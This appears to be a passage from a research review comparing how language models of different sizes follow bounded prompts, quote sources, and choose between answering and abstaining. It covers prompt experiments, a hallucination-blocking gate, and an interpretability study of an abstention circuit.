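A full bounded prompt contains several rules, and a very small model may have trouble following them all. In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) gave a similarly demanding task to SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. SmolLM2 read 300 accounts of aviation accidents and had to list safety concepts in eight categories, link causes to effects using two permitted labels, and copy supporting quotations word for word, all in a fixed format. The researchers varied the worked examples in the prompt.

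| Worked examples in the prompt | Replies that met every format rule | Quotations found word for word in the source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | No usable quotations |
| One | 53.3% | 51.8% |
| Four, the same each time | 42.7% | 54.0% |
| Four, chosen for similarity to the account | 33.3% | 59.5% |

Given written instructions but no example, SmolLM2 produced no usable quotations in 300 attempts, and 71% of its replies reached the length limit. Qwen3-8B received the same instructions for 35 of the accounts, and 78.9% of its quotations were genuine. This suggests that a larger model can follow a quoting rule without an example. However, the two models also differ in design and training, and the 35 accounts weren't a random sample.

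Choosing similar examples, instead of using the same four each time, raised the share of genuine quotations by 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.9 to 8.9) but lowered the share of replies that met every format rule by 9.3 points (1.3 to 17.0). Eight attempts with similar examples produced no reply, which accounts for up to 2.7 points of the drop. Both prompts contained the same rules and differed only in their examples, so these results are weak evidence that a small model can follow only so many rules at once and quoted better at the expense of formatting. Adding the rules one at a time would better test how many SmolLM2 can follow.

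Many of the model's errors were small. Across the four prompts, it wrote the label "RESULT_IN" 349 times instead of the permitted "RESULTS_IN". A few lines of code could correct that, and could also check quotations against the source, as Vera Zúñiga's program does.

### An instruction and a gate

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* varies the instructions given to three OpenAI models. It compares a written instruction to abstain with a gate, a program that blocks an answer if its support looks weak. In the main test of 50 questions, the supplied context contained the answer to ten. For the other 40, the answer was missing or the sources contradicted each other, and some of the prompts also demanded a confident reply. A second test used 100 general questions with no context. The table shows the share of unsupported or wrong answers in the main test, then in the second.

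| Model | Neither | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 18%, 1% | 0%, 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 20%, 2% | 0%, 2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50%, 100% | 6%, 38% | 24%, 0% | 4%, 0% |

GPT-4o-mini followed the instruction as well as the larger GPT-4o. Both models had a perfect score on the questions they should have declined, so a harder test might still show a difference between them. With the instruction, each also declined one of the ten answerable questions. The paper's 10% rate of unnecessary withholding comes entirely from those ten questions, which are too few to estimate the true rate.

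GPT-3.5-turbo is an older model, so its weaker results may reflect its generation more than its size. The test without context may also exaggerate its failures, because the scoring counted a reply as an abstention only if it began with the word "abstain". A reply such as "I don't have enough information" would correctly withhold an answer but break the format rule, so it would count as an unsupported answer.

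The gate calculates a support deficit from three measures, each between 0 and 1:

support deficit = 1 − (consistency + stability + coverage) ÷ 3

Consistency is the share of three repeated answers that agree. Stability is the similarity between the answer to the original question and the answer to a reworded version. Coverage is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied context. The gate blocks the answer if the deficit is above 0.55, which happens when the three measures add up to less than 1.35.

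The gate never blocked an answerable question, but it let through 70% of GPT-4o's and GPT-4o-mini's answers when two sources disagreed. A model that keeps to one source gives consistent answers in words taken from the context. The lowest values reported for these cases are 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26. Even combined, these values give a deficit of 0.54, which is just low enough to pass.

The gate's record without context was nearly perfect, but the test was easy. Coverage is automatically 0 when there is no context, so an answer can pass only if the other two measures are high. Every question also called for abstention, so a rule that blocked any answer without context would have scored 100%.

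In the main test, adding the gate to the instruction corrected only one more answer for GPT-3.5-turbo, and the combined method needed about 22 model calls per question. For the two newer models, the instruction alone did as well as the combined method.

A gate has the advantage of an adjustable threshold. Zhang and colleagues note that a model trained to abstain has a fixed answer rate, and they cite work showing that this rate is hard to change with prompts. This could be one reason the same bounded prompt changes some families much more than others, but nobody has tested that explanation on the models in the sensor-data audit.

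### How a model chooses between answering and abstaining

Nguyen and colleagues also looked inside their ten models for the parts that influence this choice. Before it writes anything, a language model gives a score to every word that could come next. The researchers identified 17 words that often open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Insufficient", and calculated a margin:

margin = highest score for any other word − highest score for an abstention word

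If the margin is positive, the model is about to answer. The margin is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's attention heads, which move information between words, and its MLP sublayers, which are larger units that process the information at each word. Researchers can therefore measure how much each component moves the model towards answering or abstaining.

To find the components that mattered, the researchers gave each candidate a dial that could reduce its output to zero. They adjusted the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They repeated this twice, once while pushing all the dials up and once while pushing them all down. The components whose dials resisted the push formed the "Commit-Abstain Circuit", which contained about 5% of all components in a typical model.

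The researchers propose that components that push the model towards answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that push it towards abstaining tend to act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. On this account, the model answers even though it has detected that the question is unanswerable.

They tested the account by strengthening one group of components at a time. The table shows averages for the ten models.

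| Change | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Abstention components tripled | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Answering components tripled | 41.8% | 21.0% |

The components clearly affect the decision, but strengthening them reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. An instruction that makes a model cautious about everything has the same drawback.

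Removing the answering components changed 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, although it should have made the models abstain more. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components also help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In addition, a component that pushes towards an answer on every question still counts as an abstention component if it pushes harder on the unanswerable ones. The evidence is therefore less clear-cut than the account of early answering components and late abstaining components suggests.

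A small classifier that read the circuit's activity raised the share of correct decisions from 69.2%, the models' own rate, to 81.4%, and cut the share of answerable questions that were declined from 32.0% to 12.7%. The models therefore contained useful information about answerability that didn't affect their replies. Measuring the margins for the same questions with an open and a bounded prompt would show whether the bounded prompt helps the models use this information or only makes them more cautious.

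One published case also shows the limits of treating every reply as either an answer or an abstention. A passage about a Scottish election said that many of Labour's key figures had not returned to parliament, and the question asked whose key figures had returned. Ministral 3B replied, "Labour's key figures did not return." The researchers count this as a failure to abstain, but it uses the passage to correct the question's false premise. Its only fault is strengthening the passage's claim by dropping the word "many".

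### Evidence on recent leading models

The newest closed models in these size comparisons are Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, from 2025. On Jung and Gonen's invented terms, Pro failed less often than Flash (14.0% and 22.8%), but on named entities they were nearly equal (31.8% and 33.4%). The researchers note that current chat products often search the web before answering, which helps them recognise invented names. A web search wouldn't help a model explain a private record, such as a student's sleep data.

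Singha Roy and colleagues studied research reports written by more recent models, but they tested their instructions only on GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, not on the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Their results therefore can't show whether the most capable models need such instructions less or follow them better.

Mohammadi's 30 partly answerable questions would test both possibilities with relatively few replies. Running them five times with each prompt takes 300 replies per model, so testing the five sizes of Qwen 3 would take 1,500, and adding a leading model would take 300 more. In Mohammadi's pilot, Llama 3.1 8B withheld more covered answers with the bounded prompt. Testing the Qwen 3 series would show whether this increase shrinks as models get larger.
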